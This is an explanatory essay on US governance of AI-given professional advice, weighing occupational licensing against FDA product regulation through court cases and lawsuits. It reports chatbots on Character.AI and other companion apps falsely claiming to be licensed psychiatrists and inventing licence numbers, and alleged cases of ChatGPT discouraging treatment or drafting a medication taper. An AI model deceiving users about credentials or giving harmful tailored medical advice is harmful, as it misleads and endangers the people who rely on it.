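# Regulating Professionals Versus Regulating Products in AI Governance

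## Two ways to regulate advice given with AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give the kind of advice that people used to get mainly from doctors, psychologists, lawyers and financial advisers, and many of those professionals use the same systems in their own work. A government that wants to protect the people who receive this advice has two main methods, both much older than AI. Under occupational licensing, people need the state's permission to do certain work, and the state can take that permission away. Product regulation sets requirements that a maker has to meet in order to sell a product, regardless of who uses it.

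Licensing and product regulation also have the same economic rationale, that clients cannot judge the quality of expert advice. A patient who recovers after following a treatment plan does not know whether the plan worked or the illness would have passed anyway, and a person who loses a lawsuit rarely knows whether a better lawyer would have won it. Economists call this an information asymmetry. If clients cannot tell careful advisers from careless ones, they will not pay more for care, and careless advisers have little reason to improve. Licensing has experts check the adviser, while product regulation has them check the product. The legal scholar Patricia Zettler (2018), in *Non therapeutic uses and the FDA*, writes that reviewing medical products before sale serves both to protect consumers and to generate information. Review keeps some bad products off the market and makes companies produce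 evidence that buyers could not gather themselves.

### What a licence does

A licence regulates a person's conduct. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how licensing works for American clinicians. A doctor must first earn an accredited degree, pass national examinations and complete supervised training. The licence then comes with a scope of practice, which defines what its holder may do, for which patients and with how much independence. A nurse practitioner, for instance, may have to work under an agreement with a supervising doctor. Once licensed, doctors must continue their education. A state medical board investigates complaints and can discipline doctors by fining them, ordering retraining, or suspending or revoking their licences.

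Licensing therefore acts before harm occurs, by screening applicants, and afterwards, by punishing bad conduct. Nobody inspects each piece of advice, so the system relies on effective training and on professionals having careers to lose. States also forbid people without a licence to do work reserved for licence holders or to pose as licence holders, an offence known as unlicensed practice.

### What product regulation does

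Product regulation applies to a product on the market and to the company behind it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, enforces it for medical devices. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) reproduces the legal definition of a device, which includes products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in their treatment or prevention. Both software and physical instruments can meet this definition.

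Before selling a moderate-risk device, the maker usually has to show the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. After that, the maker must maintain a quality system and report harmful events. Sanctions apply to the company. According to the National Law Review, the FDA sent a warning letter in July 2025 to WHOOP, which makes a wearable health tracker, alleging that the company had marketed a blood pressure feature without clearance. If a company ignores such a letter, the agency can ask a court to stop sales or seize the goods.

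The two approaches also differ in scale. A board that suspends a psychologist protects that psychologist's clients, while the FDA can remove a faulty product from use nationwide at once. But product regulation is much more limited outside medicine. No federal agency clears legal software before sale, so regulation of legal advice depends mostly on lawyers' licences.

### States regulate practice, the FDA regulates products

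In the United States, the states license professionals under their general power to protect health and safety. Congress has regulated medical products since 1906 under its constitutional power over interstate commerce, as the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FD&C Act)* explains. Zettler (2017), in *Pharmaceutical Federalism*, calls the distinction between practice and products the cornerstone of federalism in this field. One practical argument for regulating products federally is that a company selling one product nationwide can deal with one regulator instead of fifty.

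Zettler, who was an FDA lawyer from 2009 to 2013, thinks the line is much less clear than it sounds. In *Toward Coherent Federal Oversight of Medicine* (2015), she argues that the federal government is already "deeply entangled" in regulating medical practice, that this is lawful, and that leaving practice to the states has sometimes gone badly. Her example is a deadly 2012 outbreak of fungal meningitis linked to drug compounding (mixing medicines to order), which states were mainly responsible for overseeing.

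Zettler's later article concludes that the FDA's authority can displace state rules on medical practice in some circumstances, and it describes two court cases in which this happened. In October 2013 the FDA approved Zohydro, a high-dose opioid without features to deter abuse, and the governor of Massachusetts responded by prohibiting its prescribing and dispensing. The ban was framed as a rule for doctors and pharmacists, whose practice states regulate, but a federal judge blocked it in April 2014, reasoning that federal product law overrode it. Maine had passed a law to let in unapproved drugs from certain countries, which it framed as a matter of professional licensing, and a court blocked that law on the same grounds. The rulings suggest that a state cannot avoid federal product law just by addressing its rule to doctors, but both came from trial courts and concerned drugs, so it is uncertain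 how far they apply to software.

AI has made the division harder to maintain, because software can now perform acts that once required a state-licensed person. Utah lets a chatbot from the company Doctronic evaluate patients and renew prescriptions for roughly 190 drugs, according to the legal news service Law360. Utah and Doctronic treat this as the practice of medicine, and therefore as a matter for the state to regulate. But Penn LDI's *U.S. AI Boom Could Cause Health Care Costs to Soar* argues that the chatbot meets the definition of a device under FDA guidance.

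The FDA is considering borrowing from the licensing model by testing generative AI devices for competency, partly modeled on how clinicians earn their credentials. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes the agency's August 2026 discussion paper on the idea. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency has authority over devices able to do a doctor's job.

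### One piece of advice from four sources

A person with chronic insomnia might be advised to spend only six hours in bed each night for two weeks. This advice is counterintuitive, but it is a form of sleep restriction therapy, a standard treatment. It limits time in bed to roughly the time the person sleeps, so that they fall asleep faster and wake less often.

*Diagnosis and treatment of chronic insomnia* describes a version in which someone who sleeps six of their eight hours in bed starts with a six-hour window. The therapist then tracks sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep, which starts at 75 percent in this case. If the person averages five and a half hours of sleep a night over the following week, efficiency rises to about 92 percent. The therapist lengthens the window by 15 to 20 minutes if efficiency is above 90 percent and shortens it by the same amount if efficiency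 is below 80 percent, though never to less than five hours. Between 80 and 90 percent, the window stays the same.

So six hours is right for some people but not others, and the right number can change after a week. The whole treatment may be a mistake for some patients. *Translational approaches to influence sleep and arousal* notes that sleep restriction is not advisable for people with a seizure disorder or bipolar depression. The evidence on bipolar disorder is unsettled. *A new insomnia treatment service* (2024) cites a treatment manual that excludes anyone with a history of mania, for fear of triggering an episode, but it finds little evidence that this happens. The London trainees who ran that service admitted some bipolar patients and monitored them. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *New guideline supports behavioral psychological treatments for insomnia* gives the therapy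 only a conditional recommendation, which means that the clinician has to weigh it against the patient's situation.

A good adviser helps largely by asking the right questions before giving a number. The client hears the number but cannot easily tell whether the adviser asked those questions. Whether regulating the professional or regulating the product guards against a bad answer depends on where the advice came from.

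| Source of the advice | Licensing | Product regulation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A licensed psychologist | Reaches the psychologist | Does not apply: there is no product |
| (b) A psychologist repeating a chatbot's suggestion | Reaches the psychologist, just as in (a) | Usually does not reach the chatbot's maker |
| (c) An app sold to treat insomnia | Reaches only the clinician who prescribes the app, if it needs a prescription | Reaches the maker |
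| (d) A general-purpose chatbot, with the client alone | Usually reaches nobody | In dispute; in practice the FDA has left such chatbots alone |

The simplest case is the psychologist working without software. If she recommends six hours without asking about seizures or mania, and the client is harmed, the client can complain to the state board, which can judge her conduct against her profession's standards.

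The psychologist's position hardly changes if she took the suggestion from a general-purpose chatbot, an AI assistant not sold for any particular task, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The Federation of State Medical Boards took this view of doctors in an April 2024 report, which Samuels quotes in *AI Is Creeping Into Every Aspect of Our Lives*: "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Psychologists have their own boards, but the same reasoning applies to them, since the licence covers the decision to give the advice wherever the idea came from. A state can also attach specific AI rules to the licence. Illinois and Nevada, for example, allow therapists to use AI for administrative tasks such as transcription, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Such rules let a legislature change what psychologists do with ChatGPT without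 imposing anything on OpenAI, which makes it.

A real example of the insomnia app is Sleepio, which the FDA cleared on 5 August 2024. Made by the company Big Health, it delivers cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, which includes sleep restriction. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA files, hosts the clearance letter and the summary of the evidence. Big Health had to show that Sleepio was substantially equivalent to an earlier insomnia app, Somryst, and to provide the clinical data required for devices in this category. In a randomised trial with 336 adults, half used Sleepio and half received online education about sleep habits. After ten weeks, the Sleepio group scored 2.37 points better on a 28-point scale of insomnia severity, after statistical adjustment. Education was an undemanding comparison, because the AASM guideline advises against using it as a treatment on its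 own. The trial supports the claim that the app helps, but doesn't show whether it works as well as a therapist.

Clearance also came with conditions. The labelling must warn that the app is not a standalone therapy, and patients can get it only on the order of a licensed healthcare provider, who can follow their progress on a dashboard. This combines product and professional regulation, because the FDA has checked the app and a licensed provider decides whether it suits each patient.

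Whether an app is regulated as a medical device depends on what its maker sells it for, which device law calls its "intended use". Under the FDA's wellness guidance, a low-risk product that claims only to support "sleep management", for instance by tracking sleep trends, can stay outside device regulation, but it no longer qualifies if the maker claims it treats a disorder.

When a person at home asks a general-purpose chatbot for advice, no licence holder takes part, and the person needs no licence to ask the question or act on the answer. Unlicensed-practice law may reach the company if the chatbot poses as a professional. In a May 2026 complaint against Character.AI, Pennsylvania alleged that a chatbot on the platform had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. A chatbot that only suggests six hours in bed is not posing as a professional.

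Whether product law applies is disputed. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health, a version that draws on users' medical records, is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In January 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, showed little interest in challenging services that simply provide information. He named ChatGPT and Google and said "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Fox Business, *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*).

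Others think the FDA already has the power it needs. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the agency may infer a product's intended use from its design and from how customers are known to use it, regardless of the maker's disclaimer. Cooley's *AI chatbots medical claims draw regulatory scrutiny* (2026) likewise attributes the lack of federal enforcement to timing and resources rather than to any real gap in authority. The argument looks stronger for a product with "Health" in its name than for a general chatbot that also answers questions about sleep. For now, though, neither kind of regulation gives the client in this case much protection.

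Professional licensing and product law can each leave some uses of AI unregulated. Licensing rules cover every tool a professional uses, including general-purpose chatbots, but they don't cover clients acting alone. If a state forbids psychologists to take treatment suggestions from chatbots, their clients can still ask the same chatbots themselves. Product law applies to the maker whether the user is a psychologist or a patient, but often only if the maker claims a regulated purpose. If the FDA sets stricter requirements for insomnia apps, they apply to companies that say they treat insomnia, while a company selling a general-purpose assistant may be unaffected.

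A stricter rule for psychologists or for insomnia apps could therefore push some people towards a general-purpose chatbot that neither rule covers, an effect known as displacement. Whether such a rule protects clients on balance depends on how many people switch and how much worse, if at all, the chatbot's advice is.

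## When software practises a profession without a licence

A licensing board can suspend a psychologist, but it has no such power over a company that never had a licence. States can still act against such a company under unlicensed-practice laws. In New York, for example, the attorney general can sue any person or corporation that practises law unlawfully, and a court can punish the offender for contempt. Legislatures wrote most of these laws with human amateurs and impostors in mind. Since the late 1990s, courts have had to decide when a software company breaks them.

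### Doing the work and claiming the title

Most unlicensed-practice laws forbid both doing reserved work, such as diagnosing illness or giving legal advice, and posing as a licence holder, which lawyers call holding out. Someone who drafts a neighbour's will for a fee but admits he is not a lawyer has done reserved work without holding out. An unlicensed person who prints "MD" on a business card is holding himself out as a doctor, even if he has not treated anyone.

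Holding oneself out as a licensed professional is usually easier to prove than doing work reserved for licensees, because the claim itself is the evidence. In a case about reserved work, a court first has to decide what counts as the profession's work. For professions that work mainly by talking, courts tend to distinguish general information, which anyone may give, from advice tailored to one person.

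*Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2d Cir. 2025), a federal appeals court decision, describes how New York distinguishes practising law from sharing general legal information. Practising law there includes "the rendering of legal advice and opinions directed to particular clients". People without a licence may still discuss legal topics and publish books and guides. But a New York court found that a paralegal had practised law by using independent judgment, without a lawyer's supervision, to help a client fill out a form.

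Other fields draw a similar line between general and personal advice. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), regulators had barred Lowe from advising clients, but the Supreme Court let him keep publishing investment newsletters because their advice was impersonal. In health care, the law firm Cooley distinguishes a chatbot that offers generic tips on managing stress from one that asks about symptoms, offers a diagnosis or recommends a treatment.

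In the insomnia example, explaining how sleep restriction works is information, while asking how long a person sleeps and then telling them to spend six hours in bed looks much more like advice. A general-purpose chatbot does both, often in the same conversation. It is one product offered to everybody, as a book is, but each answer depends on what the user has said, as a professional's would. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 use the professions' distinction, forbidding "tailored advice that requires a license" without suitable involvement by a licensed professional. That rule governs how people use the service, and ChatGPT can still answer such questions.

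### Legal software from 1999 to 2026

The best-known early case concerned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with more than a hundred legal forms, from leases to wills. It asked users questions, suggested documents and adapted them to the answers. A committee appointed by the Texas Supreme Court sued the publisher, Parsons Technology, and in January 1999 a federal judge in Dallas ruled that selling the program in Texas was unlicensed practice of law. Parsons argued that practising law required personal contact with a client, and the program warned users that it could not address their exact situation, but neither point changed the outcome. The judge accepted that no single feature might amount to legal practice, but found that the program as a whole went beyond a book of forms with instructions. The ruling rested on the program doing work reserved for lawyers, since Parsons had not presented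 it as a licensed lawyer.

The ruling lasted about five months. The Texas legislature amended the law to exclude the sale of software, books and forms from the practice of law, provided that the product clearly states that it is "not a substitute for the advice of an attorney". A federal appeals court then vacated the injunction. In effect, the legal test now depended on the product's disclaimer rather than on what the software does. A chatbot company could argue that the same provision protects it in Texas today, although the legislature was thinking of form-filling programs.

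LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, met the same objection in several states. Its customers answered a questionnaire, and software used the answers to complete a document. In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), a federal judge in Missouri refused to reject before trial the claim that this was legal practice. The judge reasoned that a customer who buys a blank form does the work alone, whereas LegalZoom's employees had programmed the questionnaire using Missouri law and checked the answers. The company settled, so the case produced no final ruling. In 2014, South Carolina's Supreme Court accepted that the service was lawful there. LegalZoom fought the North Carolina State Bar for years before settling in 2015. It agreed to have a local lawyer review its templates and to tell customers that the forms did not replace a lawyer's advice.

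These disputes were also about doing work reserved for licensed professionals. The Missouri reasoning fits chatbots poorly because it depended on people having written legal rules into the program, and OpenAI's staff don't write rules for Missouri wills into ChatGPT. A court could therefore conclude that ChatGPT is further from practising law than LegalZoom was, even though ChatGPT's answers are far more tailored to each user.

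DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". An Illinois law firm sued it for practising without a licence, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay had harmed it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, later alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's. The FTC's final order, issued in February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The case resembles a holding-out case, but the FTC brought it under consumer-protection law, and it concerned the quality of the service rather than a missing licence. DoNotPay could presumably have made the same claim lawfully if tests had supported it.

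In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, alleging unlicensed practice of law, abuse of process and interference with a settlement. Nippon had settled a disability claim with a woman who later wanted to reopen it. According to the complaint, ChatGPT encouraged her doubts about her lawyer, whom she dismissed, and then helped her prepare dozens of court filings that Nippon had to answer. OpenAI said the complaint had no merit. Nippon is an unusual plaintiff for such a case because unlicensed-practice law exists mainly to protect the person who receives the advice, and Nippon was the woman's opponent.

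### Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies

Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, is mainly about "holding out", which means presenting oneself as a licensed professional. In *Character flaw*, the law firm McDermott calls it the first enforcement action alleging that an AI chatbot practised medicine without a licence.

The state filed the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) on 1 May on behalf of its medical board. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to do any of the following:

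1. practise medicine and surgery
2. purport to practise them
3. hold oneself out as authorised to practise by using a title such as "physician"
4. hold oneself out as authorised in any other way

Character.AI lets users create chatbot characters and talk to ones made by others. A state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

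The investigator told the chatbot that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. It mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and to have practised for seven years. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave an invalid licence number, PS306189.

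The state argues that using the title of psychiatrist and giving a false licence number were each enough to break the law. It therefore does not have to prove that the conversation amounted to psychiatric care. The Act also lets the board obtain an injunction without showing that anyone was injured. In its complaint, the state seeks no money, only an order that the company stop practising medicine unlawfully.

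Character Technologies replied that its characters are fictional and exist for entertainment. Disclaimers in the chat tell users to treat everything a character says as fiction and not to rely on characters for professional advice. Cooley nevertheless thinks unlicensed practice appears easy to prove under such a broad statute, and warns that a regulator could use a disclaimer as evidence that a company knew the law. The fiction defence still has some force, since an actor who plays a doctor is not practising medicine, but it is weaker when a user asks directly about a licence and gets a false answer. A court would also have to decide whether the company made the claim at all, because users create the characters and a language model writes the replies.

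The case may never answer those questions, because Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Bankruptcy automatically halts most lawsuits against a company. Federal law exempts governments enforcing their regulatory powers, and the exemption may well cover a suit that seeks only an order to stop. But states cannot assume that it applies. Law360's *Pa. Ch. 7 Judge Pans NJ AG In Remanding 'Ghost Gun' Suit* reports that a federal bankruptcy judge in Pennsylvania criticised New Jersey's attorney general for doing so in her case against an alleged seller of gun kits.

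The sale of the business could matter more. Character.AI announced in December 2026 that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. If the sale goes through, an order against the old company would achieve little unless it also bound the new owner.

Other services had the same problem as Character.AI. Spotlight PA, a news organisation, repeated the state's method on ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* (White, 2026) reports that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when asked. The reporter chose a ready-made character or, where necessary, wrote a description that would produce a doctor, then listed hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. The behaviour was easy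 to obtain a month after Pennsylvania sued, but the test doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter it, especially on services where the reporter had to create the doctor.

### Suits over ChatGPT's medical advice

Several people sued OpenAI in 2026, arguing that ChatGPT practises medicine by giving medical advice. They do not have to allege that it pretended to be a doctor.

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 22 July. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. He argues that ChatGPT went beyond providing information and practised medicine. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. CBS News' *ChatGPT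 gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes another California case, in which the plaintiff's side alleges that ChatGPT broke state law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

The parents of a woman with epilepsy make perhaps the clearest allegation that ChatGPT did reserved work. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that it designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping their daughter alive. A leaflet might tell patients to reduce such drugs gradually and under supervision, but a schedule for one patient is what a neurologist would provide. If the parents prove their account, OpenAI will find it hard to call the answer general information.

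These plaintiffs have a heavier burden than Pennsylvania, because people who sue for damages normally have to prove that the defendant's conduct caused their injury, and a missing licence does not prove that by itself. A ruling for them would also have much wider consequences. If Pennsylvania wins an order, Character Technologies could comply by preventing its characters from claiming licences. But if giving a user a tailored answer about medication is practising medicine, OpenAI breaks the law whenever ChatGPT does so, however good the answer is, and software cannot get an ordinary medical licence. Judges may prefer to decide such cases on narrower grounds, such as whether the company was negligent or the product defective.

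State attorneys general can also avoid the question of whether software is practising a profession without a licence. According to McDermott, Florida's attorney general relied on consumer-protection law when suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026.

### Laws that cover only titles and claims

Some legislatures have written rules specifically for AI presented as a professional. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies the state's existing rules on healthcare titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. These companies may not use wording in a product's advertising or functions that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The boards that license health professionals can enforce the law against them.

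Tennessee's SB 1580, enacted in 2026, prohibits developers and deployers from advertising or representing to the public that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. It does not prohibit the conversations a chatbot has with users. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Tennessee in its list, but "ban" overstates what this law does.

A chatbot can therefore comply with both laws by saying that it is an AI and not a therapist, and by making no claim to do a therapist's job. It can still ask about a user's sleep and recommend six hours in bed. The disclosure gives the user some protection, because people may give too much weight to advice they believe comes from a psychiatrist. But it does not change the advice, and nobody has checked whether the advice suits the user.

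Legislatures can restrict both titles and practice. Cooley describes a 2026 Delaware law that forbids a "nonhuman entity" to use titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse" or to practise medicine in the state. The ban on practice could apply even to a chatbot that does not use such titles, but only if a court finds that its answers amount to practising medicine. The suits against OpenAI face the same difficulty.

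Title rules are popular partly because they are easier to defend in court. The Constitution gives fraud little protection, and a false licence number is close to fraud. But a state can go too far in controlling professional vocabulary. The Center for Individual Rights' *CIR Statement on Chiles v. Salazar* describes the group's challenge to a Louisiana law that stops licensed counsellors from calling their work "psychological". Such a rule would be harder to defend if the description is accurate.

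### How far free speech protects advice

A law against unlicensed advice restricts what people may say, so it can conflict with the free speech protections of the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The outcome often depends on how closely a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must prove that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few rules survive. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy because the rule need only advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

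Until 2018, several federal appeals courts gave less protection to what they called professional speech. The Supreme Court rejected that category in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*). California had required some pregnancy centres that oppose abortion to tell clients about state-sponsored services, including abortion. The Court held that speech does not lose protection merely because a professional is speaking. It kept two exceptions, for rules that require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts and for rules on professional conduct that affect speech only incidentally.

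The conduct exception became the main dispute in a Texas case about Ronald Hines, a retired veterinarian who answered pet owners' questions by email. Texas required veterinarians to examine an animal or visit its premises before treating it. Hines had posted a disclaimer saying that he could not offer a specific diagnosis or treatment, and no one had complained about his advice, but the state put him on probation for a year, fined him $500 and made him retake part of his licensing exam.

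In *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), the Fifth Circuit ruled for Hines. The court found that Texas was regulating his speech directly, because all he did was send emails, and that the rule failed even intermediate scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Telehealth Veterinarian Wins Speech Suit Over Emailed Care* (2024) quotes the judge's finding that the state had not shown the harms it feared "are real". Texas probably weakened its case by letting doctors treat human patients remotely without first examining them in person. But Hines had a veterinary licence, so the court was not deciding whether Texas could require one.

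The case *Upsolve* raised that issue directly. The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train people who were not lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers sued over debts. Defendants fail to appear in 70 to 90 percent of these suits and lose by default. New York offers a one-page form for responding, but some of its tick boxes refer to doctrines such as laches (unreasonable delay in bringing a claim) that few people without legal training would recognise. The volunteers would advise people whether to respond and which boxes to tick. Both sides in the case agreed that this would be unlicensed practice of law.

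New York argued that its licensing rule regulated conduct, because an adviser applies legal knowledge to a client's facts before anybody speaks. The Second Circuit disagreed, since the rule applies only once the adviser tells the client something. But it held that the rule was content-neutral, because it covers advice to creditors and debtors alike and depends on the speech having a particular purpose and setting. The rule therefore had to satisfy only intermediate scrutiny, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge.

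New York then won, in a ruling the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported in March. The Institute for Justice, which represents Upsolve, objects that under the ruling no possible evidence could show that a licensing law like New York's restricts too much speech. The Supreme Court has since declined to review the Second Circuit's 2025 decision, and Upsolve has appealed the new ruling to the Second Circuit. Shapiro's *Amicus Brief* supports Upsolve, arguing that New York should have to show with evidence that the advice harms people.

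Colorado barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, while allowing them to offer acceptance and support. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law. On 31 March 2026, about three weeks after the earlier March ruling, the Supreme Court ruled for her by eight votes to one in *Chiles v. Salazar*. The majority held that calling therapy a "treatment" does not turn speech into conduct and that Colorado was favouring one viewpoint over another, so the lower courts had reviewed the law too leniently.

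Colorado's law restricted what licensed counsellors such as Chiles could tell clients. The state conceded that life coaches and other people without licences could lawfully give the advice she wanted to give, so clients could still hear it from less regulated sources.

Commentators disagree about how much *Chiles* weakens licensing in general. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that it will affect challenges to other laws on medical practice. A critical article, Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*, argues that it dramatically shrinks the power of governments and professions to limit what professionals say. The technology trade group NetChoice sees consequences for online speech too, although its *SCOTUS to Colorado* maintains that the decision only clarified existing law.

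The opinion gives states some room. The majority distinguished licensing laws, which have traditionally set the qualifications a person needs before practising, from laws that dictate a professional's point of view. A rule that nobody may practise psychology without a licence is closer to a traditional licensing law. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that a viewpoint-neutral law would raise "a different and more difficult question".

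States also make a broader argument, which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson adopted in her dissent. Much professional care consists of talking, and patients rely on the state to ensure that this care meets a standard. If speech-only treatment gets full First Amendment protection, a state could discipline a surgeon for a bad operation but might struggle to discipline a therapist for harmful therapy. The majority answered that malpractice suits are different because the patient must prove an injury and its cause. That answer leaves a remedy for people who have been harmed, but it does less for a board that wants to act before harm occurs.

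### What courts have not settled about chatbots

None of these free-speech rulings concerned software, and it is uncertain whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But the judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. That right could matter more than any speech right the company has itself, because a user who asks about insomnia has an interest in the answer even if no one counts as having said it.

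If the First Amendment applies, states will probably find rules against false titles easiest to defend. An order that stopped a chatbot from giving advice tailored to a user's situation, even though it made no false claim to a licence, would face more serious objections, and the result might depend on the court. Under the approach in *Hines*, a state would need evidence that the harm is real and that its rule reduces it. In August 2025, the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, also struck down the application of a licensing law under intermediate scrutiny in *Richwine v. Matuszak*. But the trial judge in *Upsolve* upheld New York's rule without requiring evidence of harm.

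Besides giving advice, chatbots also draft documents. The Second Circuit expressly left open whether drafting legal pleadings is speech or conduct, and much of what Nippon alleges ChatGPT did was drafting. If courts treat drafting as conduct, a state could have more power over a chatbot that writes a motion than over one that explains how to write it.

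## When software is a regulated product

Whether software is regulated as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. The test under unlicensed-practice law is whether the software does a profession's work or claims a professional's title.

### How software becomes a medical device

Regulators use the term "software as a medical device" for a program that serves a medical purpose by itself, as opposed to one that merely runs a machine such as a scanner. In the United States, such a program must meet the same legal definition as any other device. The definition covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, as well as products intended to affect the structure or function of the body, according to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). Congress has removed some software from the definition, including programs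 that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease.

Whether software is regulated as a medical device then depends on its intended use, which FDA regulations define as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. The agency can judge that intent from what the company says and how it designs and distributes the product, without having to discover what anyone privately had in mind. Under a limit added in 2021, the agency will not infer a new intended use for an already authorised device solely because the company knows that doctors use it in another way. That limit would not obviously help a company whose chatbot was never authorised.

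The FDA decides separately whether each function of a product is a medical device. A hospital's record system might include a function that predicts sepsis, which is a device, but also a billing function, which is not. This approach is hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots, because users ask about recipes, taxes and chest pain in the same text box.

If a function is a device, its risk determines how much review it needs. The FDA has three classes:

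- Class I devices carry the lowest risk. Their makers must follow general rules, such as registering with the FDA and reporting harmful events, but usually do not need review before sale.
- Class II devices carry moderate risk. Most makers show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, as Big Health did with Sleepio. If nothing comparable exists, the maker can ask the FDA to create a new category, through a process called De Novo classification.
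- Class III devices carry the highest risk. The maker must show independently that the device is safe and effective.

The FDA can clear a product without proof that it makes patients healthier. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* describes an analysis of the 1,357 AI devices on the FDA's list as of December 2025. Researchers had tested only three of them for improvements in patients' health. Many AI devices help doctors read scans, so a trial that measures patients' health is not always the obvious test. But when a company shows that its device is equivalent to an earlier one, gaps in the earlier device's evidence can carry over to the new device.

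### What a disclaimer can and cannot do

A disclaimer matters because the FDA treats a company's statements as evidence of a product's intended use. If a company says that its app tracks sleep and does not treat insomnia, that statement supports its case that the app is not intended for medical use, as long as the advertising and design are consistent with it. The disclaimer carries less weight if they suggest a medical purpose.

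*Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) describes an extreme example. Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an app with an estimated five million downloads, included an "AI Doctor" that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The app first told users that it was no substitute for professional advice. It then offered five doctor characters, each labelled as an expert in a medical field, which suggested diagnoses and treatment plans. When a tester described chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, the chatbot suggested jet lag and missed the possibility of a pulmonary embolism, which can be fatal. Freyer and colleagues concluded that the app was a medical device because it claimed a medical purpose. This is their legal opinion, not a regulator's decision, but a company that names its product "AI Doctor" will struggle to deny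 that purpose.

OpenAI is a harder case. If a clinic built a diagnostic service on OpenAI's models, OpenAI could cite its usage policy, which prohibits tailored advice without a licensed professional, to argue that the clinic had chosen the medical purpose. That argument is weaker for ChatGPT's own answers, because OpenAI decides how ChatGPT responds to a question about symptoms.

OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment addresses the legal test more directly. Martin and Peile reply that the product's intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them to care. The FDA could point out that the product is designed to draw on users' medical records, while OpenAI could answer that people need help understanding their records even if nobody is diagnosing them. The FDA has not taken the question to court.

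*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) documents that disclaimers inside answers have become rarer. A warning in the terms of service may still help the company legally, but it does little for a user who never reads it. The Texas law on legal software is more lenient toward companies than device law, because a clear disclaimer is enough to keep a program from counting as the practice of law.

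### Wellness products and enforcement discretion

Health software can also avoid FDA review because it is low-risk. The agency's general wellness policy covers apps that only support better sleep, as well as some products that link a healthy habit to living well with a chronic disease, if the link is well accepted.

Under a separate practice called enforcement discretion, the FDA accepts that a product may be a device but chooses not to enforce the rules. One example in the agency's executive summary is software that offers people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety rises. Another is software that sends reminders and motivational guidance to people recovering from addiction. Both serve people with recognised disorders, so neither is a pure wellness product, but the FDA considers the risk low.

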